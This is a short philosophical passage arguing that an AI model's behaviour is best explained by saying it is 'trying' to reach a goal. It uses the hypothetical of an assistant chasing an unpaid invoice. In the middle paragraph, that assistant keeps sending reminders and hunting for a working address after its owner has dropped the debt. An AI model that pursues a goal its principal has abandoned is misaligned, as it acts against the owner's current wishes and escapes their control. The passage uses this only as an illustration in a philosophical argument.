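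The vocabulary test gives a different result. Suppose an assistant's notes contain the instruction "get me paid as soon as possible", and we replace its GPT model with Claude, which has billions of different weights. Both versions draft the missing invoice. If we describe them by their weights, we have two separate facts. If we say the assistant is trying to get its owner paid, we describe both and can also predict that either version will look for another address if the email to the publication bounces. We would miss that regularity without "trying" or a similar word. We don't need such a word for the news alert, because its keyword and rule explain everything it does.

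The assistant can keep pursuing the goal in this explanation after its owner has dropped it, which counts against a reply that defenders of the search view might make, that the goal is the owner's. Suppose the owner decides on Wednesday to let the debt go but forgets to tell the assistant. On Thursday the assistant still sends a reminder, and when it bounces, the assistant finds the right address and tries again. The goal recorded in its notes now predicts what it does, while the owner's current wishes don't. A letter already in the post would also arrive after its writer had changed his mind, but it couldn't respond to a wrong address by finding the right one.

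The timer hardly matters to this result. If the owner had asked for the reminder on Tuesday and the assistant had worked on it until Thursday, we would have to explain the second attempt in the same way.
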